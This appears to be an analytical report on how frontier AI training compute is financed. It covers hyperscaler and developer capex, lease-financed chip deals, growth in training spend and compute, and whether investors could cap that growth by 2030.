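# Capital budgets for frontier AI infrastructure and whether investors could cap the growth of training spend

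## What capital budgets pay for, and what it means for money to be the limit

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of its time. It is produced by a training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months processing data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. The companies and divisions that carry out the largest runs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown several-fold a year. The chips need buildings with large supplies of power and cooling, and somebody has to pay for all of this before it earns any money.

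Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment, and a capital budget is a company's plan for that spending. The largest capital budgets in AI belong to the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives data and energy as examples of bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Money could be another, because investors might decline to fund the next round of growth even where the chips and electricity exist.

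### Where a dollar goes

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to finance AI chips for Anthropic. An insurer, for example, might lend through a fund managed by the investment firm Apollo. The money goes to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company created for this deal to borrow, own the chips and collect the lease payments. It buys racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Most of the lenders also have a backstop, which is a promise by a third party to cover defined losses. In this deal, the backstop comes from the chip company Broadcom, which benefits commercially from every extra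 TPU system.

Other lenders pay for the buildings that house the racks. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the same program, they put $3.2 billion into project companies sponsored by the developer TeraWulf. Those companies build and own the halls, a cloud company named Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Anthropic therefore owns neither the machines nor the buildings, and its own capex is small compared with its lease commitments. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started.

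The path is shorter through a hyperscaler. An investor buys a new Alphabet bond, or Alphabet's shareholders leave the cash from its advertising business in the company. Alphabet buys the chips and the building, keeps both, and rents out the capacity or uses it. Google told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026. Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses, such as the systems that recommend videos.

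Investors can also put money into the developer directly. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, listed about 801 million shares to be sold by the company and about 24 million to be sold by existing holders. Anthropic receives money only from the shares it sells itself. Anyone who buys the stock later on the exchange pays another investor, so that money doesn't fund compute. The share price still matters because it determines how much the company could raise by selling more shares.

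However a developer gets its money, it has to divide its chip-hours between research and serving users. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by the news site The Information, estimated that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, and other research. The final-run shares at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, were 23% and 12%. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio also held at Anthropic in 2025, which is a guess, final training runs accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's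 compute spending.

### Cash, profit and the price of money

If a company buys a $60 server that works for six years, it pays the full $60 in cash at the start. Accountants spread that cost over the six years by subtracting $10 from profit each year, a charge called depreciation.

Now let customers pay $25 a year to use the server, with $5 going on electricity and repairs. Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, is $20 a year. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex, so it is minus $40 in the first year and plus $20 in each of the next five. Profit, before interest and tax, is a steady $10. Over the whole six years both add up to $60. They differ only in timing, but a company that keeps growing never gets to the comfortable later years. Here is the same business buying twice as many servers each year, with every server earning from the start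 of the year in which it arrives:

| Year | Servers bought | Cash capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $60 | $20 | −$40 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 2 | $120 | $60 | −$60 | $30 | $30 |
| 3 | 4 | $240 | $140 | −$100 | $70 | $70 |

The company's profit has risen sevenfold and every server pays for itself, yet it needs more outside money each year than the year before. The five hyperscalers were moving toward the same position in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that their combined cash capex was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

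The profit column also depends on a judgment about the server's useful life. If the server is worthless after three years, depreciation is $20 a year and the profit disappears, although the cash paid in the first year is the same.

Profit and cash flow can differ for reasons unrelated to hardware, so a net loss doesn't necessarily show how much a company spent on chips. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), $72.4 billion of expense came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and the operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put the company's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

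The cost of capital is the annual return that lenders and shareholders require on the $60 they supplied. A lender who wants the $60 back in six equal yearly payments needs $12.11 a year at 5.75% interest and $13.18 at 8.5%. Those are the rates on two parts of the AI XPV debt, the first with Broadcom's backstop and the second without. The higher rate raises the yearly payment by about 9%, and a server that nets $20 a year from the $25 customers pay can cover either. Interest would have to reach about 24% before the payments took all $20. If customers paid only $19 a year, that threshold would fall to between 10% and 11%. Lenders therefore have good reason to worry more about future rents than about a percentage point or two of interest.

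### Four amounts that people mix up

"AI spending" can mean the cost of one training run, a developer's yearly compute bill, a hyperscaler's capex, or the capex of the whole industry. The largest of these is at least a thousand times the smallest.

To cost a single run, Denain and Wu divide the operations by what a chip really delivers in an hour and multiply by the rental price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

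Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, needs about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $187 million. With Denain and Wu's ranges for the main phase of training, 15% to 35% utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million, so published cost figures for single runs should carry wide margins of error.

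Epoch AI has also estimated the cost of training runs by adding the hardware's depreciation during the run to the cost of the energy it uses. By this method, a run that occupies a $10 billion cluster for three months of its six-year life costs one twenty-fourth of the cluster's price, or a little over $400 million, plus electricity. But someone has to finance the full $10 billion before the run can start. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, as of July 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The true record may well be higher, because developers of closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

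A developer's yearly compute bill covers training runs, experiments and serving users. Anthropic's was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion annualized, according to Epoch AI's financial data. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The bill is an imperfect measure of how much computing a developer buys, because prices vary with the length of the commitment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. That is about half the quarter's bill. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of the fall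 in Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, from 19% to 15%, to the same purchases.

A hyperscaler's capex is larger still, and a good part of it is unrelated to any frontier developer. Alphabet's guidance for 2026 (its public forecast, which it can revise) was $175 billion to $185 billion when 24/7 Wall St. (2026) quoted it in May. That money pays for Google's search and advertising systems and for serving ordinary cloud customers, as well as for AI models. Some hyperscaler spending also goes to future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

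Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that industry-wide AI capex would approach $1 trillion annualized in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's output. A $500 million training run is about 0.05% of that capex.

Adding these amounts together would count some spending twice. When Anthropic rents a machine that Google bought, the machine's cost appears once in Alphabet's capex and again, in installments over several years, in Anthropic's compute bill. The purchase also comes first, so a cut in capex this year would make capacity scarcer or more expensive for developers only later. The five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Industry capex could therefore fall for a while without training spend falling, provided that the developers outbid other users for the available compute.

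### When money is the limit

A constraint is binding if relaxing it slightly would allow faster growth, while relaxing the others would not. A developer with money for 100,000 chips but electricity for only 60,000 gains nothing from a bigger loan. With a larger grid connection, it can install more chips the same month. Once it has power for 150,000, money becomes the binding constraint.

In practice, financial and physical limits are hard to separate, because money often loosens a physical limit. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as capacity ran short, but Anthropic still got its machines by paying more, so the chip shortage became a higher cost. Whether money is the limit also depends on the time allowed. A transformer that no factory can deliver this year at any price may be easy to buy in three years if someone pays for a new factory now.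 The limit may also differ between Alphabet and a young cloud company with few assets to borrow against.

Finance can limit spending in three ways. The first is that capital can become too expensive. Projects go ahead only if their expected return exceeds the cost of capital, so the weaker ones drop out as that cost rises. Lenders to AI XPV who had no backstop from Broadcom wanted 8.5%, compared with 5.75% for the largest group that had one. That gap somewhat overstates the value of the backstop, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

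Lenders can also ration credit, capping the amount they lend whatever rate the borrower offers. Banks and insurers limit their exposure to any one company, and past a certain point a higher rate doesn't compensate the lender because it makes default more likely. Rationing is hard to recognize from outside. For example, only $4.5 billion of AI XPV's $34.5 billion came without a backstop. Lenders may have been unwilling to supply more on those terms, or nobody may have asked them to because cheaper money was available.

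A company's owners may also refuse to spend money it has, because they prefer dividends or less risk. How much their refusal matters depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, and a separate trust has the right to elect most of the board, so outside shareholders who dislike the budget can sell their shares but cannot vote it down. Managers may also choose to limit spending themselves. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to enormously different compute needs a year or two later. A company that buys enough compute for the top of that range could go bankrupt if its needs turn out to be at the bottom.

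Sources disagree about whether capital limits frontier training now. The Information has presented capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. It combines an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of as much as $50 billion per gigawatt of data-center capacity with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, for a total approaching $7 trillion. Epoch AI's study of the Anthropic deals argues that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, because investors supplied nearly $50 billion of debt for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's work on compute shares suggests that financing could become a constraint later. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, fourfold yearly growth would require the industry to more than double its capex every year from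 a base of around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Lenders could therefore be willing to fund the data centers now planned but unable to fund several more doublings of capex.

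## How fast training compute has grown and what continued growth would cost

The number of further capex doublings the industry would need depends on where the growth in training compute has come from. Developers bought more hardware, each dollar of hardware delivered more computing, training runs lasted longer, and the leading developers took a larger share of the world's chips. Run length and chip share both have limits, and once developers reach them, growth has to come from better chips or more spending.

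Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend has held, someone has since done a run several times larger, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Breaking the growth into factors

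Leaving aside changes in utilization, the compute in a training run is a product of three things:

operations = price of the hardware × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI has estimated most of the relevant rates, though over different periods:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
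| Cost of the final training run | 3.5× | since 2020 |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | since 2020 |
| Computing per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Cash capex of the five hyperscalers | 1.7× | mid-2023 to early 2026 |
| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3× | since 2022 |

The 3.5-fold annual growth in training cost already includes the 1.4-fold growth in run length, because Epoch AI counts the hardware's depreciation only during the run. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 shows that the price of the cluster grew about 2.5 times a year. For compute to have grown fivefold a year, computing per dollar must also have improved by about 1.4 times a year, which is between an older Epoch AI estimate of 1.35 and the newer one of 1.49.

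Direct estimates of the first factor, growth in hardware spending, are less consistent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that the upfront hardware cost of AI clusters rose 1.9 times a year, while its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used about three times a year for the largest training run. A reasonable middle figure is 2.5, and at that rate extra hardware spending accounts for more than half of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Longer runs account for about a fifth, though Epoch AI's own estimate is about a third, over a period that starts in 2018.

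Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and predictions of a billion-dollar run by 2027 were usually based on their work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, cites both that rate and a faster one, a factor of 3.5 a year, measured since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million. After four more years of growth, a run in 2030 would cost about $17 billion at the older rate and about $75 billion at the newer one.

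The upfront price of the cluster is even larger. In Epoch AI's 2025 projection, continuing the trend requires a single cluster worth $200 billion by 2030. In its conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then lose enthusiasm, and the figure levels off at $30 billion. Most of the gap comes from how much investors are willing to fund.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

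A developer that starts a run early gets more training time but commits itself to older chips and algorithms. Suppose it wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If progress in hardware and algorithms compounds at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years is worth

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

relative to what the same budget could do with the technology available at the deadline. The expression is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, a little under nine months. With uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI's range is six to fourteen months, and its central estimate has the trend in run length reaching the limit in May 2027.

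Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a looser limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029. In its data, frontier training compute grew 4.8 times a year, but it estimates that growth would have been only 3.2 times a year if every run had lasted one year. Runs could have stopped getting longer much earlier than either analysis suggests. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had already settled at about two months by 2025, in which case longer runs have stopped contributing to compute growth.

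A limit on run length raises the upfront cost of hardware, though not the cost per operation, because a developer that can't run a cluster for longer needs a bigger one. With run length fixed and computing per dollar improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, fivefold annual compute growth requires the price of the cluster to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year instead of 2.5. Over three years, upfront capital would increase 38-fold rather than 16-fold.

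Once runs stopped getting longer, the cluster's computing capacity, as opposed to its price, would have to grow the full fivefold a year. The largest sites have grown more slowly so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. That is close to the 3.6 times a year that fivefold compute growth needs while runs are still lengthening 1.4-fold. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it first, the record will have grown more slowly, at a little over twofold a year. Developers can get around the limits of one site by training across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5,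 but they still have to pay for the chips.

### How much computing the industry's capex buys

The five hyperscalers' cash capex grew about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's fit to their accounts. Each year, chips have historically offered about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the year before. Together, these rates imply that new computing capacity would grow about 2.2 times a year, but Epoch AI measured growth of 2.7 times for 2025.

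Most of the gap comes from the timing of chip generations. In 2025 buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. Epoch AI found that the average performance bought per dollar of AI chip spending rose 91% that year, compared with 23% the year before. Growth of 1.7 times in spending and 1.91 times in performance per dollar would give combined growth of 3.2 times, which is more than the measured figure.

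That overshoot has at least two causes. Capex also pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment, whose value for money doesn't double when Nvidia releases a new chip. The measures of computing also differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts 8-bit operations when it converts chips into H100-equivalents, whereas the performance-per-dollar series multiplies each chip's peak operations by the number of bits per operation. The 2.7 figure implies that a dollar of capex bought about 59% more computing in 2025 than in 2024.

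Over a longer period the discrepancy disappears. Performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, and 1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5, which matches the yearly growth in new capacity that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The older figure of 1.3 is too low for recent purchases. But 2025 was an unusually good year, whereas from 2023 to mid-2024 performance per dollar improved at only 6% a year. A projection of compute from capex over one or two years could therefore be far too high or far too low.

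New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed considerably. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### The developers' share of the world's chips

Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of computing, which is possible only if frontier developers use a growing share of that supply or run their chips for longer. Epoch AI asked in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* how long developers' share could keep growing.

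Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, at 0.62 million. These are medians with wide ranges, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but buyers need time to install them, so 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

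OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the working total under the first assumption and 24% under the second. Epoch AI's own estimate of their combined share, made in May, was 15% to 20%. All five developers together had 38% under the first assumption and 51% under the second.

A developer's share changes by a simple rule:

share after *t* years = share now × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)^*t*

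In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing. They quadruple their computing every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and roughly 80% within five. A few months later they would have every AI chip in the world, so the growth rates have to converge before then.

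Five years is probably too long an estimate. The world stock tripled in 2025, but the quarterly additions to it are growing only 2.5 times a year, and a stock can't keep growing faster than its additions. If the developers still grow four times a year and the world stock grows 2.5 times, the two companies' share would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years, by the end of 2028. Counting all five developers also shortens the estimate. If they start at 38% and outgrow the world by a third each year, they reach 80% in a little over two and a half years.

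In 2026, compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI was still growing faster than total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists annual growth as fourfold for Anthropic's spending, threefold for OpenAI's, and 2.6-fold for total capacity. Because rental prices are rising, the spending figures may overstate growth in the number of chips the companies use.

The headroom is also harder to use than it looks as a percentage, because cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining capacity to other customers under long contracts. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This increased Anthropic's own share, but the chips came from another frontier developer, so the combined share of the five didn't change.

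A developer could also devote more of its existing chips to a single training run. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while running, so one run could grow faster than its developer's total supply of chips for several years. But the developer would have to take those chips from experiments, which produce methods for the next model, or from serving customers, who provide the revenue. A company short of computing power for both seems unlikely to do this for long.

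Once the shares stop rising, the developers' growth depends on the industry's. Over several years, capex must grow by the desired growth in compute divided by the improvement in computing per dollar. For compute to grow fourfold each year, capex would have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or 2.7, each year. Even if hardware improved every year as much as it did in 2025, the factor would be 2.1. Epoch AI's conclusion that capex would have to more than double each year therefore holds under all of its hardware estimates. To keep capex growth at 70%, chips would have to deliver about 2.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, and no year since 2023 has come close.

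The fourfold growth would end at this point, but Epoch AI doesn't predict that progress would stop. Even flat capex would add to the stock of chips for years, and each year's new chips would be better than the last.

### The bill as a share of the economy

Epoch AI's round figure for AI capex in 2027 is $1 trillion. Growth of 70% a year from there gives $4.9 trillion in 2030. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $131.9 trillion in 2027 and $158.4 trillion in 2031, which implies about $151 trillion in 2030. For the United States, Radio Moldova reports an IMF projection of $37.7 trillion in that year. The table compares three paths, assuming that computing per dollar keeps improving 1.49 times a year:

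| Capex growth per year after 2027 | Growth in new computing capacity | Capex in 2030 | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | about 1.5× | $1.2 trillion | 3% | 0.8% |
| 1.7× | 2.5× | $4.9 trillion | 13% | 3% |
| 2.7× | 4× | $19 trillion | 51% | 13% |

The first row is close to what stock-market analysts expect. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts are often slow to revise their forecasts for distant years, so this isn't strong evidence that spending will level off. But if the 70% trend continued, it would surprise the analysts whose forecasts investors use.

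There are few historical comparisons, and the estimates differ. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) estimates that investment in the telecom boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2% of US output in 2000, shortly before it collapsed. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which manages money that finances AI chips. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the telecom peak at about 1.5%. It estimates that the capex of the five hyperscalers was 1.2% of US output in 2025 and will be 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, which puts AI above the telecom peak from 2026.

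Estimates for American railways vary much more widely. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate of 6% of output in the late 1800s, while Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts the 1870s boom at 2% to 3%. AI investment already matches the lower railway estimate but remains below the higher one. The largest modern comparison is housing investment, which Slok puts at 6.6% of output in 2005.

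At 13% of US output, the 70% path would be about twice the highest of these peaks. That comparison overstates the difference a little, because it divides worldwide spending by the output of one country. Epoch AI puts the American share of hyperscaler capex at roughly 70%, which would reduce the 13% to about 9%, still well above the peaks for railways or housing. Hyperscaler capex also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 somewhat overstate AI spending.

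Spending would also grow unusually fast. Slok calculates that data-center capex is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of US output a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing at its fastest and 0.15 for telecom. On the 70% path, it would rise by more than three points a year after 2027. An economy can devote that much to one kind of investment only by cutting back elsewhere, borrowing much more from abroad, or growing faster.

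### Growth that pays for itself

All of these percentages are calculated with the IMF's output forecasts held fixed. If AI made the economy much larger, or earned enough revenue to repay its investors, the same capex would be easier to afford.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much productivity growth companies must expect to justify their planned spending. They assume that the $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it in 2022. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2.45 trillion, enough to maintain that stock and multiply it by about 2.7. In the model, companies want capital in proportion to their productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify this spending. That increase alone adds about five percentage points to US output by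 2030. With two more increases of the same size, the total addition is 58 points.

Assuming that companies invest sensibly, this method shows what they would have to believe, but not whether they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, or a race in which every company builds for a market that only some of them can win. They also cite a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If that is anywhere near correct, even the capex planned for 2027 is too high.

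The 70% path needs more spending than any of their scenarios. In their model, replacing equipment after 2030 costs $3.2 trillion a year with two further jumps in productivity, compared with $4.9 trillion of capex on the 70% path.

Their assumptions also give a rough idea of the earnings required. If capex follows the 70% path and a quarter of the stock wears out every year, the companies would own about $8.8 trillion of equipment at the end of 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a 15% return. With another 25% to cover wear, the equipment would have to earn 40% of its value each year, or $3.5 trillion, after electricity and staff costs. If AI suppliers captured half of the value they created, AI would have to raise world output by about $7 trillion, or 4% to 5%. On the path that keeps compute growing fourfold, the equipment would have to earn $11 trillion, and AI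 would have to raise world output by about 14%.

Some of the money could come from other companies' sales or from wages, without any increase in total output. But the sums far exceed current revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026. It had more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable.

Spending on this scale could still be rational. *AI in 2030* describes an economic model by Erdil and colleagues in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the best level of AI investment quickly reaches a double-digit percentage of world output, because the payoff is most of the economy. But the justified investment is much smaller if a very large run automates only some tasks, or if companies take years to reorganize around it.

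*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much a developer should spend on training to maximize its profit. It finds no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon, provided that chips, algorithms and data use keep improving. The paper takes training spending to be growing fivefold a year at present. If chips stop improving, that is faster than the most profitable rate, even under the paper's most favorable assumptions.

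Investors would also have to commit money before they knew the result. When spending grows 2.7 times a year, each year's capex exceeds that of all previous years combined. Lenders and shareholders would judge each new round by the revenue from a much smaller set of data centers, many only recently switched on.

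## Announced capital plans and the cash available to pay for them

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $515 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year guidance totals $720 billion to $740 billion. To meet it, they would have to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, when they spent a record of just over $210 billion.

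### The 2026 plans and how they changed

The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars. Microsoft's growth rate comes from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report on the company's results by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

| Company | January guidance for 2026 | July guidance | October guidance | Third-quarter capex | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | +118% |
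| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | +114% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | +80% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | +30% |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 | +84% |

The January column is less reliable than the others. Its entries total $630 billion to $660 billion, and the Microsoft figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate. The midpoint of the other three companies' combined guidance rose from $505 billion to $560 billion, about 11%. The dates are also approximate, because Amazon gave its figure of about $200 billion in February.

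The later columns match what the companies told investors. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the $220 billion figure in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave a figure of about $170 billion for the calendar year. Alphabet raised its guidance twice. The financial data company FactSet (2026) records an increase to $180–190 billion with the first-quarter results, so the $175–185 billion that 24/7 Wall St. quoted in May was the original range.

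Amazon's 2026 capex guidance of about $220 billion is hard to reconcile with its accounts. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, which implies net capex of about $211 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, and CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* gives $89.9 billion for the first nine months of that year, so roughly $38 billion of the $211 billion fell in the last quarter of 2025. Capex for January to September 2026 was therefore about $172 billion, which leaves $48 billion of the guidance for the fourth quarter, far less than Amazon spent in the third. Either Amazon made some large payments early, or it will spend more than $220 billion this year.

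Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September. To reach the bottom of its announced range, it needs to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to land within its own range.

The companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving totals. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald also quotes guidance that spending will "accelerate", and thinks a total of $1 trillion across the four companies is likely.

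### How firm an announcement is

Some announced plans would cost a company more to abandon than others. The hardest to abandon are signed purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or capacity in the future that don't yet count as capex. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of these at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than four and a half times its capex guidance for 2026 and about five years of its operating cash flow at the current rate.

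However, much of the $924 billion will never become capex, because the contracts cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some of the hardware is inventory for the TPU systems that Google sells to other companies. Payments also continue past 2031. The total therefore shows how much of its future cash Alphabet has already committed, but it's a poor guide to how many data centers the company will build in any one year.

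Signed leases that haven't begun are nearly as firm. Alphabet put its "pre-commencement leases and other obligations" at $152 billion on its October earnings call. Its quarterly filing lists $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that have not yet started, so the other obligations are presumably about $21.5 billion. Rent normally starts when the building or power plant is ready, so the timing of the payments is less certain than the amount. FactSet estimated in July that the five hyperscalers together had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments not yet recorded as debts on their balance sheets.

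A company can change its guidance at the next earnings call without paying anyone. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity. But by then the four companies had spent about 70% of the year's planned total, and contracts presumably covered much of the rest. The remarks about 2027 are much easier to abandon, because wording such as Amazon's "meaningfully more" doesn't specify an amount.

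The last category is the letter of intent, which records a deal that two companies hope to make. Usually neither owes the other anything if the talks fail. Adding the headline amount to capex guidance is a mistake for that reason, and also because the same money will appear later in some company's guidance or lease commitments if the deal goes through.

An investor revolt would therefore take effect slowly. It could stop a letter of intent from becoming a contract, and it could flatten the growth planned for 2027. But Alphabet would still have to pay for chips it had agreed to buy or negotiate its way out of the contracts.

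### What the totals hide

The four guidance figures measure different things. The companies acquire some of their equipment through finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Microsoft counts the value of these leases in its capex. Amazon's guidance is for cash spending. Meta's includes principal repayments on its finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes. So a data center on a finance lease could raise Microsoft's capex all at once and Meta's a little each year.

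FactSet expected the five hyperscalers' cash capex to total more than $690 billion in their 2026 fiscal years, while the companies' own guidance for calendar 2026, which included finance leases and customers' prepayments, totaled nearly $800 billion.

Part of that gap comes from differences in companies' fiscal years. Oracle's ends in May and Microsoft's in June, so Microsoft reported its July-to-September spending as the first quarter of fiscal 2027. On July 22, The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) put Microsoft's guidance at roughly $190 billion "for the year", while Fitzgerald's July figure for calendar 2026 is $175 billion. The two figures may cover different years, or Microsoft may have lowered its forecast when it reported later that month.

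Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

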